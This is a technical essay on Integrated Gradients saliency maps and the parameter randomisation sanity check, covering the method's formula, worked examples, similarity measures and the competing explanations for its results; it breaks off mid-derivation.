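# Why Integrated Gradients Fails the Visual Parameter Randomisation Test, and How It Can Be Changed to Pass

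## Integrated Gradients and the parameter randomisation test

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains a neural network's prediction for a single input by giving each input feature a number, called its attribution, that represents the feature's contribution to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to image classifiers, text models and a chemistry model. People usually view the attributions for an image as a saliency map, a picture in which each pixel's brightness or colour shows its attribution.

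A year later, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested IG and several other methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the saliency maps from before and after. IG's maps for the randomised network still looked much like those for the trained one. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the problem lies with IG, the way people draw its maps, or the test.

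### Class scores, gradients and saturation

An image classifier takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class it knows. Each colour value is a feature, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, has 150,528 features. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. An attribution method explains one output at a time, usually the score of the class that the network ranks highest. Sundararajan and colleagues used the probability, while Adebayo and colleagues used the logit.

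The gradient of that score with respect to the pixels contains one slope for each colour value. The slope is the rate at which the score would change if that value changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. In a linear model the slopes are the weights, and analysts have long multiplied each weight by the value of its feature to see what drove a prediction. Gradient times Input applies the same method to neural networks by multiplying each colour value by its slope.

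A slope, however, describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. A network's score can climb steeply as a feature appears and then level off, which is called saturation. The slope at the input is then close to zero, even though the feature is responsible for the score. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post about the method on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, gives the example of a fireboat photograph that a network labels "fireboat" with probability 0.999961. Gradient times Input, summed over the whole image, comes to only 0.000046. This is because the probability jumps early as the image brightens gradually from black to normal, and is flat once the brightness has passed about a fifth of its final value. Some of that flatness is due to the softmax, since a probability cannot rise above one. Logits have no such ceiling, but the units inside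 a network can level off as well.

### The formula

IG gets around saturation by averaging the slopes over the whole way from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual input. For an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a network output $F$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

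As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. For image models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline. It contains no objects, and the network's score for it is close to zero, so the attributions can be interpreted as describing the input alone. They note that an image of random noise would also contain no objects, but that a black image may give cleaner pictures of edges.

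The formula is a product of two factors, and most of the later dispute is about the difference between them. The first, $x_i - x'_i$, is the input multiplier, which depends on the image and the baseline but not on the network's weights. The second is the averaged gradient, the mean slope along the line, which does depend on the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) calls the full product global IG and the averaged gradient alone local IG.

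Computers replace the integral with a sum. The program takes a number of evenly spaced images between the baseline and the input, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients and multiplies by the input multiplier. Between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. With a single step and a baseline of zeros, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out, IG turns into Gradient times Input. For a linear function the two agree exactly at any number of steps, because the slopes are the same everywhere. (Adebayo and colleagues print the linear case with an extra factor of one half. That must be a slip, since the attributions would then add up to only half of the output.)

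The property that exposes the slip is completeness. The attributions of all features sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

To prove completeness, let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. By the chain rule, the rate of change of $g$ is the sum, over all features, of the input multiplier times the slope. The integral of this rate from 0 to 1 is both the total change in the output and the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal. The proof requires $F$ to be continuous and to have a gradient almost everywhere, which holds for the usual image networks. Completeness also lets users check their numerical approximation of the integral. If the attributions do not add up to the difference in scores, the approximation needs more steps.

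The input multiplier also makes the attribution exactly zero for any feature whose value equals its baseline value, whatever the network does with that feature. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero attribution in every network. In MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits, nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image are black.

### A worked example

Take a function of two features that rises and then hits a ceiling:

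$$F(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + 2x_2,\; 6), \qquad x = (4, 2).$$

At the input, $x_1 + 2x_2 = 8$, which is above the ceiling, so $F = 6$ and both slopes are zero. Gradient times Input therefore gives both features an attribution of zero.

For IG with the baseline $(0, 0)$, the points on the line are $(4\alpha, 2\alpha)$ and the sum is $8\alpha$, which reaches 6 at $\alpha = 3/4$. The slopes are 1 and 2 over the first three quarters of the line and 0 over the last quarter, so the averaged gradient is 0.75 for the first feature and 1.5 for the second. Multiplying by 4 and 2 gives each feature an attribution of 3. The total is 6, as completeness requires.

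With the baseline at $(0, 2)$ instead, the second feature starts at its final value. The output at the baseline is 4, the points on the line are $(4\alpha, 2)$, and the function reaches its ceiling halfway along the line.

| Baseline | Input multiplier | Averaged gradient | IG attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 2) | (0.75, 1.5) | (3, 3) | 6 |
| (0, 2) | (4, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 |

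The function is the same in both rows. In the second row, the output is twice as sensitive to the second feature as to the first, but IG gives the second feature zero because IG only accounts for differences from the baseline, and this feature is at its baseline value. Local IG would rank the second feature first.

### From attributions to a picture

Integrated Gradients gives each pixel of a colour photograph three attributions, one per colour channel, but a heatmap needs one value per pixel. The code on Unofficial Google Data Science adds up the three absolute values. Adding the signed values instead lets opposite contributions cancel. A pixel with attributions of +2, −1 and −1 scores 4 if the absolute values are added and 0 if the signed values are added.

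A map of the combined scores can be absolute or signed. An absolute map shows only the size of each attribution, while a signed map also shows whether it is positive or negative, usually with two colours. The choice can affect how the map is interpreted. In signed maps from a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative attributions inside the lesions and positive ones around the rim, and concluded that the network attends to the boundary of a lesion. An absolute map would not have shown this difference in sign.

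The last step is rescaling. Adebayo and colleagues scale each map to the range from −1 to 1. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to the first version of the test, describes maps in which the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest 255. Both methods remove the overall size of the attributions, so a map whose attributions sum to 10 and one whose attributions sum to 0.01 can look equally bright. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that rescaling hides completeness, but argue that this doesn't affect how people perceive the picture.

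Some displays, including the blog post's, also multiply the photograph by the map so that unimportant pixels go dark. The photograph then affects the final image twice, through the input multiplier and through the display.

### The test, step by step

The parameter randomisation test needs a trained network, an image and an attribution method. Adebayo and colleagues ran it on Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and on small networks trained on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. The cascading form of the test works as follows.

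1. Compute the saliency map of the image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one that produces the class scores, with random numbers drawn from a narrow bell curve around zero.
3. Compute the map again for the same image and compare it with the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, compare again, and go on until no trained weight is left.

For Inception v3, the researchers worked block by block in 17 stages, resetting each block's weights and its other trainable values. The test also has a layer-by-layer form, which randomises one layer at a time while all the others keep their trained values, to isolate how much a map depends on each layer. Drawing the random weights from a uniform distribution gave the same findings.

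The companion test, data randomisation, trains a second network with the same architecture on the same images but with shuffled labels, until it has memorised more than 95% of them. It then compares the method's maps for the two networks. If the maps stay the same, the method cannot explain anything about the relation between images and labels.

Developers still run the test, often in altered form. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting weather models, applied it to IG by randomising all the weights at once, five times over with different random draws. It also compared the random networks' maps with one another as a baseline. The random networks' maps always resembled one another more than they resembled the trained network's maps. This result comes from a model of the atmosphere and does not settle how IG behaves on photographs.

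### Measures of similarity

The simplest way to compare two maps is to look at them side by side, which is why this version of the test is called "visual". Adebayo and colleagues also used three numerical measures.

Spearman rank correlation ignores the values and compares the order. It ranks the pixels of each map from lowest to highest and then correlates the two lists of ranks. If no two pixels tie, it equals

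$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$. The result is 1 for identical order, about 0 for unrelated maps and −1 for reversed order. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, the workshop paper in which the test first appeared, chose it because the main use of a saliency map is to rank the parts of the input.

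Ranking signed rather than absolute values makes a great difference to the rank correlation. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 4, −3, 2 and −1 in the trained network, and 4, 3, −2 and −1 after randomisation. The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1, but the rank correlation of the signed values is 0.2. Adebayo and colleagues report both versions.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality and compares two pictures patch by patch. For patches $A$ and $B$ at the same position, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give it as

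$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A, B) = \frac{k_1 + 2\, m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{k_2 + 2\, v_{AB}}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}.$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the means of the two patches, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are their variances, $v_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants that depend on the range of the values. The first fraction is large if the patches are about equally bright, and the second is large if light and dark fall in the same places. Adebayo and colleagues used patches five pixels wide.

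The third measure compares edges using a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels and records how strong the edges are in each direction within each cell. The measure is the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms, so two maps that outline the same bird will score as similar even if their fine detail differs. Adebayo and colleagues applied SSIM and HOG only to maps that kept their signs, and only for ImageNet photographs, because they thought the digit and clothing images were too artificial for these measures.

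To see what values unrelated maps give, they compared the IG maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all the measures were below 0.005. A value near zero therefore indicates unrelated maps. There is no agreed value above which a method fails the test.

### What a failure implies

The test is based on the idea that a network's weights hold everything it has learned, so an explanation must change with the weights to help someone find a fault in the network. For example, the gradient map of the linear function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new map. A map that doesn't depend on the weights looks the same whether or not the network has a fault.

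The clearest case in the 2018 study is another method, guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Its map of an X-ray from a network trained to estimate children's bone age was virtually indistinguishable from its map for the same network with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a neural network.

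Sarpong and Commey stress that an explanation method must pass the test but that passing is not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative. Whether a method passes is also a matter of judgement. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease classifiers, tested SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Its rank correlation was still 0.75 after randomising the top layer and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only once earlier layers were random too. The researchers called this a partial failure.

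IG is harder still to judge because the result depends on the measure. Its maps still look like the image after randomisation, but the rank correlation of the signed attributions falls to zero. Sarpong and Commey even list IG among the methods that pass. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the visual failure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues blame the formula, because multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map regardless of the weights. Sundararajan and Taly argue that the attributions do change in sign and size, but that taking absolute values and rescaling hides the change from the viewer. Binder and colleagues fault the test, because it scores noisy maps highest and leaves much of the network's computation intact when it randomises from the top layer down.

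## The view that the formula copies the input into the map

Adebayo and colleagues argued that IG's maps survive randomisation mainly because the formula multiplies the image into every map. This input multiplier does not depend on the weights, so viewers recognise the image whether or not the network has learned anything. They also pointed to the architecture of convolutional networks, which tends to bring out edges even when the weights are random. The two effects are easy to confuse because either one can make the object in the image recognisable.

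### Results on trained and randomised networks

All three networks in the study had learned a lot that randomisation could destroy. Inception v3, the large one, ranks the correct class in its top five for 93.9% of ImageNet's test photographs. Of the two small networks, the convolutional one, which slides small filters over the image, classified 99.2% of MNIST's test digits correctly. The fully connected one, in which every unit of the first layer receives every pixel, classified 98.7% correctly.

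Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the cascade with a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. The bird is still recognisable in IG's maps after they randomise several of the 17 blocks, and the same is true of Gradient times Input. For IG, the rank correlation of the absolute values, SSIM and the HOG measure all stay high, but the rank correlation of the signed values falls to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. Sundararajan and Taly base their defence of IG on this change of sign.

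On Inception v3 the signed curve for IG coincides with the curve for the plain gradient, a method the researchers say passes, so by that measure IG is just as sensitive to the weights. They therefore did not class IG as an outright failure, as they did guided backpropagation and a method derived from it. They described it as a case in which the visual impression and the numerical ranking disagree. The structure of the photograph also stayed visible in IG's maps when they randomised any single layer and left the rest trained.

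Adebayo and colleagues changed their explanation between the two versions of the study. In the earlier workshop paper, they used 200 photographs from ten classes and found that the rank correlation for IG and for the plain gradient fell at first, then held steady as they randomised the middle blocks. They conjectured that the maps mostly reflect a network's lower layers, and that the architecture largely determines what those layers respond to, with or without training. They did not mention the input multiplier as a cause until the longer paper, where it became the leading explanation for IG.

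Maps from methods related to IG also survive randomisation on other networks. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the cascade on two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and on ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Some methods kept the structure of their maps even when every weight was random. One was LRP-ε, which coincides with Gradient times Input in some simple networks. Its maps on VGG-16 kept a rank correlation of 0.341 and a HOG similarity of 0.457. On the transformer, no method kept a rank correlation above 0.454. Such values are far below those of an unchanged map, but also far above the near-zero values of unrelated noise.

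### Results with shuffled labels

The data randomisation test supports the copying view in a different way, because its second network has memorised shuffled labels. Its weights are therefore far from random, but they contain no information about how digits relate to their correct labels.

IG's maps for this network changed visibly, especially in their signs, but the digit was still easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues found that this effect was strongest on MNIST, where the background is exactly zero, and saw a similar one on the clothing images. They warn that an analyst who relied on the picture alone could mistake the map of the network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation.

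One reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper was not fully convinced that this test shows what it should. A network that memorises images may use the same features as one that classifies them, in which case similar maps would be correct. This objection has some force for methods whose maps depend on the weights, but it does little to defend IG on MNIST. There, a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero in any network, so the shape of the digit appears in the map whatever the weights are.

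### One image and two sets of random numbers

To isolate the effect of the multiplier, Adebayo and colleagues removed the network. They took an ImageNet photograph $x$ and drew two random vectors $u$ and $v$, each with one number per colour value. They compared the product of $x$ and $u$ with the product of $x$ and $v$, using all their similarity measures. The random vectors stand in for the gradients of two unrelated networks, so any similarity between the products must come from the photograph.

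They found that the photograph dominated its product with the random vectors, even when those vectors changed drastically. They conclude only that methods that approximate input times gradient "could conceivably mostly return the input" when the gradients look like noise. The experiment was a test of multiplication, so it applies to IG only to the extent that the averaged gradient of a randomised network resembles random numbers.

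A reviewer doubted that the effect would hold on photographs, expecting that large enough noise would change the rank correlation there. If the noise has a mean of zero, its size doesn't matter, because doubling every number in $u$ doubles every attribution and leaves the ranks unchanged. How similar two products are depends on how the pixel values are distributed, and the reviewer was right to suspect that MNIST is a special case, as a short calculation shows.

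### Why noise times an image looks like the image

The simplest case is a linear model, with output $w \cdot x$. Its gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the averaged gradient is also $w$, and IG is exactly the input multiplier times the weights:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\, w_i .$$

If the weights are random, the gradient map is white noise, while the IG map is a noisy version of the image. The stray factor of one half in the published version doesn't affect this, because it scales all pixels alike and the display rescales them anyway.

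For a deeper network, write $\bar g_i$ for the averaged gradient of feature $i$. Suppose that in a randomised network $\bar g_i$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation $s$ for every feature. The mean absolute value of such a variable is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the expected size of an attribution is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\mathrm{IG}_i| = \sqrt{2/\pi}\; s\, |x_i - x'_i| \approx 0.8\, s\, |x_i - x'_i| .$$

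With a black baseline, the difference between the input and the baseline is the pixel's value. A pixel of value 0.8 is therefore on average four times as bright in the absolute map as a pixel of value 0.2, as it is in the photograph.

The copy looks speckled because the standard deviation of $|\bar g_i|$ is about three quarters of its mean, so single pixels often differ a good deal from this average. But people see patches of pixels rather than single ones. A five-by-five patch contains 75 colour values, and if their gradients are independent, the speckle averages out to about 9% of the patch's brightness. The large shapes of the photograph therefore remain clear even though the fine grain is random.

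The expected signed attribution, by contrast, is zero for every pixel, however bright, because $\bar g_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive. Attributions from two random networks have similar sizes to the extent that both follow the image, but their signs differ at half of the pixels.

This is enough to reproduce the split between the absolute and signed rank correlations. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a digit image are black, and tied pixels get their average rank. The black pixels have an attribution of exactly zero in both networks, so they fill the bottom of both absolute rankings, and the stroke's pixels fill the top. Even if the ranks within the stroke are unrelated, the rank correlation of the absolute values is about 0.98. It would still be about 0.97 if the second network ranked the stroke's pixels in the opposite order to the first. If the signs are random, the rank correlation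 of the signed values is zero.

Almost any weights would give IG a high absolute rank correlation on such images, so we learn nothing about the network from a high value. The effect is weaker for photographs, because few of their pixels are exactly at the baseline value. If the differences from the baseline spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the gradients are independent noise, the absolute rank correlation is about 0.4. Summing three colour channels with similar values would raise it somewhat, because the sum is less noisy than each channel.

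The reviewer who raised the case of MNIST had a more general objection to the multiplier. Methods of this type treat zero as special. This makes sense for digits, where zero means there is no stroke, but is hard to justify in a photograph, where a black object is as real as a white one. The reviewer considered this the main reason to avoid such methods, and the resemblance after randomisation only a side effect.

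### Whether a random network's gradient is noise

The derivation assumes that the averaged gradient has a mean of zero and an even spread. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved a similar result for the gradient at a single input. Their network has one layer of filters, a ReLU, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero, and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. All weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. As the number of filters grows, the gradient map approaches normal noise with a mean of zero and nearly the same spread at every pixel.

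The proof uses the central limit theorem. Each pixel's gradient is a sum over many filters, and each term is a filter weight multiplied by a top-layer weight. The top-layer weight is independent of the filter and has a mean of zero, so the sum has a mean of zero.

The image does leave a small trace, because it determines which units are switched on. Nie and colleagues describe this information as buried in the noise. By their formula, it is roughly 0.6% of the total variance for 3×3 colour filters moving one pixel at a time over a 224×224 image. They argue that the result is unchanged by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, and holds approximately for deeper networks. In their experiments, the gradient map of a randomly initialised VGG-16 looked like noise.

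IG averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the image instead of using a single gradient, but it equals Gradient times Input exactly when the network has only ReLUs and no biases (the constants that a unit adds to its input) and the baseline is zero. In that case, multiplying the image by a positive factor multiplies the input of every unit by the same factor, so no unit switches on or off along the path and the gradient stays the same.

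Real networks have biases, and the study randomised those too, but the results are close to this ideal. The two methods' rank correlation curves coincide on the fully connected MNIST network, and their SSIM curves coincide on Inception v3.

With biases, the gradient can change along the path. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) analysed how quickly it changes in randomly initialised ReLU networks. In deep feedforward networks, the gradients at different inputs are almost unrelated, and their correlation halves with each additional layer. If the path runs through many such gradients, averaging them makes $s$ smaller, but the mean remains zero and the spread remains even. Rescaling the map for display hides the smaller $s$, so the copy appears whether or not the gradient changes along the path.

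This theory covers only the end of the cascade, when all the network's weights are random. After the first few steps, most of the lower layers still have their trained weights, and neither proof applies. The test compares the randomised network's map with the trained network's map, so the derivation also needs the trained map to contain the image. The multiplier ensures this for pixels at the baseline value, where it is zero. For other pixels it depends on the trained gradient, and a network that reacted most strongly to the darkest parts of a photograph could offset the multiplier.

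### Edges from the architecture

Even without a multiplier, a convolutional network with random weights can produce a map with recognisable outlines. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this on about the smallest convolutional network possible. It applies one filter $w$ of three by three weights at every position of a grey image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds everything up:

$$F(x) = \sum_{i,j} \max\big(0,\, (w * x)_{ij}\big).$$

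Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i,j)$ is on and 0 if it is off. Each pixel away from the border feeds into nine units, and its gradient is the sum of the weights that connect it to those that are on:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+q}\; w_{kq} .$$

The gradient depends on the image only through nine on-or-off values, so it can take at most 512 different values across the whole picture. In an area of uniform brightness, the nine units all receive the same input and are either all on or all off, so the gradient is either the sum of the nine weights or zero throughout the area. Where the brightness jumps, some units are on and others off, and the gradient takes other values. The boundary therefore shows up in the map even though the filter was not trained to find it.

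The same thing happens in one dimension, with a row of six pixels, three dark and three bright. Each unit weights the pixel to its left by 0.5, its own pixel by −1 and the pixel to its right by 0.3. The end pixels repeat beyond the border, and the baseline is zero.

| Pixel | Input | Filter result | Unit | Gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.04 | off | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.04 | off | 0.5 | 0.1 |
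| 3 | 0.2 | 0.14 | on | −1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.46 | off | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −0.16 | off | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | −0.16 | off | 0 | 0 |

Only the third unit fires, because it is the only one with a bright pixel on its right and a dark pixel in the centre. The gradient is therefore the filter around the step and zero everywhere else. The network has no biases, so the gradient is constant along the path and IG is the gradient times the input. The attributions 0.1, −0.2 and 0.24 add up to 0.14, which is the network's output. Both the gradient map and the IG map show only an edge.

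Reversing the signs of the filter, to −0.5, 1 and −0.3, turns on every unit except the one just before the step. If the dark and bright stretches are long enough for the ends not to matter, the gradient is −0.5 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.2 in both, and 0.7, −0.8 and 0.5 around the step. The gradient map is a uniform grey with an edge in it, and looks the same on the dark and bright sides. IG multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives 0.04 on the dark side and 0.16 on the bright side, so its map shows the signal faintly, along with its outline.

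A random filter's weights are as likely to have a positive sum as a negative one, so about half of random filters behave each way.

### Separating the two effects

The copy of the image comes from the input multiplier, which IG shares with Gradient times Input but not with the plain gradient. The edges, which also appear in the plain gradient, come from how convolution and ReLUs react to changes in brightness. Dropping the multiplier, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues tried, can therefore remove the copy but not the edges.

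How strong the edges are depends on the network, and the two pieces of theory seem to conflict. The small network of Adebayo and colleagues gives clean edges in the gradient map, while the one analysed by Nie and colleagues gives noise. They differ in the layer above the filters. The Adebayo network adds up all the positions with equal weight, so a uniform area of the image gets a uniform gradient. The Nie network gives each position its own random weight in the top layer, so the gradient varies at random even where the image is uniform.

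Large classifiers have elements of both, since their upper layers are usually convolutional or fully connected, and some average over positions before the last layer. Their gradient maps should therefore show a mixture of noise and outlines.

One reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues called the analysis of the small network "rather hand wavy" and pointed out that the maps of the junco include many parts of the bird that are not edges. For IG, the multiplier accounts for those parts, since it fills in the bright areas between the edges. Another reviewer questioned whether edges are a failure. A network with one convolutional layer and a sum is a kind of edge detector, so a map full of edges could describe it correctly. Adebayo and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that a randomly initialised network trained on a single image can remove noise and fill in missing areas, and that a map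 which ignores the weights may still be informative about the architecture.

### The comparison with edge detectors

An edge detector uses no model, so its output stays the same under any randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output with saliency maps from the trained Inception v3 and found some of them strikingly similar. The edges often fell on the object that the network had named, so a person who expects the map to explain the classification will easily see an explanation in them. The researchers therefore warn of confirmation bias. They also multiplied an image by the edge detector's output, and the result looked much like some of the saliency maps.

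The closest matches in that comparison were guided backpropagation and its variants, not IG. A more recent study of trained networks by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, also found the resemblance for IG, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Trained networks use edges, as another reviewer remarked, so a map that correctly describes such a network should contain many of them.

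Guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test even though its formula has no input multiplier. It discards negative gradients during the backward pass, so it adds up only the random filters that respond positively to each patch. Nie and colleagues proved that with enough filters this sum approximately restores the image, whichever class is being explained.

### Where the copy does not appear

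If the copying view is right, the copy should fade when the averaged gradient is concentrated in one place instead of spread evenly. The weather model in *GNN-VIEW* is such a case. It forecasts the whole state of the atmosphere from 166 input fields, such as temperature or wind at a given height, but each explanation concerns one quantity at one location. Information travels only a limited distance across the model's grid, so the attributions are almost zero except near the target. The baseline is the long-term average of each field, so the multiplier measures how unusual the weather is. The spatial pattern of IG's attributions had almost no correlation with that of the inputs.

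This result is weaker evidence against copying than it looks. The attributions are signed, and if the correlation used the signed values, random signs would bring it to zero even if the attribution magnitudes were exact copies of the input magnitudes. When the researchers summed absolute values over the whole map and ranked the fields, IG's ranking did resemble a ranking by input magnitude. They also avoided rank correlation for comparing maps, because the many entries close to zero would have inflated it. The black background of MNIST digits has the same effect.

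## The view that the scores change and the display hides it

On the copying view, the fault is in IG's formula, but Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three researchers who introduced IG, place it in what people do with the attributions afterwards. They answered the workshop version of the test in the same year and objected to two of its choices. Adebayo and colleagues had taken the absolute value of every attribution before comparing the maps, and had ranked all the pixels of a digit image, including the black ones, to which IG gives zero in any network. In their view, both choices make two maps seem alike even when the new weights have changed the attributions thoroughly.

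### The experiment on digits

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascading randomisation on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, from the output layer down to the first convolutional layer. At each stage they computed the rank correlation between IG's attributions for the trained and the randomised network in three ways, and averaged the results over 50 randomly chosen digits.

| Attributions in the ranking | Rank correlation after randomisation |
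|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | stays near 1 |
| Absolute values, non-black pixels only | drops to about 0.4 once the output layer is random, then levels off |
| Signed values, all pixels | falls to 0 |

In their abstract, they say that the attributions become uncorrelated after correcting for both choices. But restoring the signs alone brings the correlation to zero, even with the black pixels included. Leaving out the black pixels without restoring the signs lowers it only to about 0.4.

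They also added up the signed attributions in each map and found that the total approached zero as more of the network was randomised. By completeness, this total equals the network's score for the digit's original label minus its score for a black image, so it shrank because that difference shrank. How far it shrinks depends partly on the size of the random weights, which in this test come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. Weights ten times as large in the output layer would give a total ten times as large.

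Finally, they drew the maps of a few digits with positive and negative attributions in separate colours. Parts of an 8 changed from positive to negative as they randomised more layers. The trained network's attributions covered whole strokes, while those of the randomised networks looked disjointed.

### How shared zeros raise the correlation

The first row of the table follows almost entirely from the black pixels. Suppose that a fraction $z$ of the pixels has zero attribution in both maps, and that the absolute values of the rest are unrelated between the maps. We divide the ranks by the number of pixels so that they run from 0 to 1. The zeros rank lowest in both maps and share the average rank $z/2$. The ranks of the other pixels spread evenly between $z$ and 1, with a mean of $(1+z)/2$ and a variance of $(1-z)^2/12$. The average ranks of the two groups therefore differ by one half for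 any $z$.

Since the non-zero pixels are unrelated across the two maps, only this gap contributes to the covariance of the ranks:

$$\text{covariance} = z(1-z)\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 = \frac{z(1-z)}{4}.$$

The variance of the ranks contains the same term plus the spread among the non-zero pixels:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{z(1-z)}{4} + (1-z)\,\frac{(1-z)^2}{12}.$$

Dividing the first by the second gives the rank correlation:

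$$\rho = \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}.$$

| Share of pixels that are zero in both maps | Rank correlation of otherwise unrelated maps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 |

Sundararajan and Taly found the effect by simulation. They took two random positive vectors with 784 entries, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and set more and more of the same entries to zero in both. With half of the entries set to zero, the correlation between the vectors was already above 0.8, in line with the formula.

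If the non-zero pixels have rank correlation $r$ among themselves, the numerator becomes $3z + r(1-z)^2$. At $z = 0.8$, the overall rank correlation stays between 0.97 and 1, however the new weights change the scores on the digit's strokes.

This effect does not occur with signed attributions, because their zeros rank between the negative and the positive values. If a fraction $p$ of the non-zero attributions is positive in one map and a fraction $q$ in the other, the same calculation gives a covariance of $z(1-z)(p-\tfrac12)(q-\tfrac12)$. This is zero when either map has as many positive as negative attributions, as a randomised network's map does on average. Taking absolute values sets $p=q=1$, which restores the covariance of $z(1-z)/4$.

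### The floor at 0.4

The correlation over the non-black pixels levels off at about 0.4 instead of falling to zero. Sundararajan and Taly explain this by the input multiplier. They argue that once the output layer is random, the attributions amount to the image times a vector of random numbers, and the image is the same in both maps. To check this, they computed the correlation between the absolute values of two such products. It averaged 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437, close to the level where the networks' curve settled.

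The defence of IG and the copying view therefore share a mechanism, in which the multiplier makes the maps of unrelated networks resemble each other. They differ on whether this resemblance counts against IG.

A short calculation shows where a number like 0.424 comes from. With a black baseline, the size of an attribution is the pixel's value times the size of its averaged gradient, so the logarithms add up:

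$$\log|\mathrm{IG}_i| = \log x_i + \log|\bar g_i| .$$

Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the pixels, so it leaves the rank correlation as it was. Two unrelated networks share the first term but not the second. Let $V$ be the variance of $\log x_i$ over the non-black pixels. If $\bar g_i$ is Gaussian noise with a mean of zero, the variance of $\log|\bar g_i|$ is $\pi^2/8$, or about 1.23, whatever the size of the noise. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of logarithms is then

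$$\frac{V}{V + 1.23}.$$

This formula only approximates the rank correlation, because it correlates the logarithms instead of their ranks. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $V$ is 1 and the formula gives 0.45, while the exact rank correlation is 0.41.

The measured 0.424 would correspond to a $V$ of about 0.9, so pixel values would typically differ from their geometric mean by a factor of about 2.6. That is plausible for handwritten digits, whose strokes are nearly white in the middle and fade through grey at the edges, but Sundararajan and Taly do not report the variance.

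The floor also depends on the image. It is zero when all the non-black pixels have the same brightness, and it rises with contrast. An absolute rank correlation of 0.4 is therefore no evidence that a map ignores the weights. It should be compared with the floor for the same image, not with zero.

### Why the signed correlation had to fall

The fall of the signed correlation to zero looks like the best evidence for IG, but it follows from a symmetry that has little to do with how good the attributions are. The logit of a class is a weighted sum of the activations $h_k$ in the last hidden layer, plus a constant. The constant has no gradient, and IG's path depends only on the image and the baseline, so

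$$\mathrm{IG}_i(F) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathrm{IG}_i(h_k).$$

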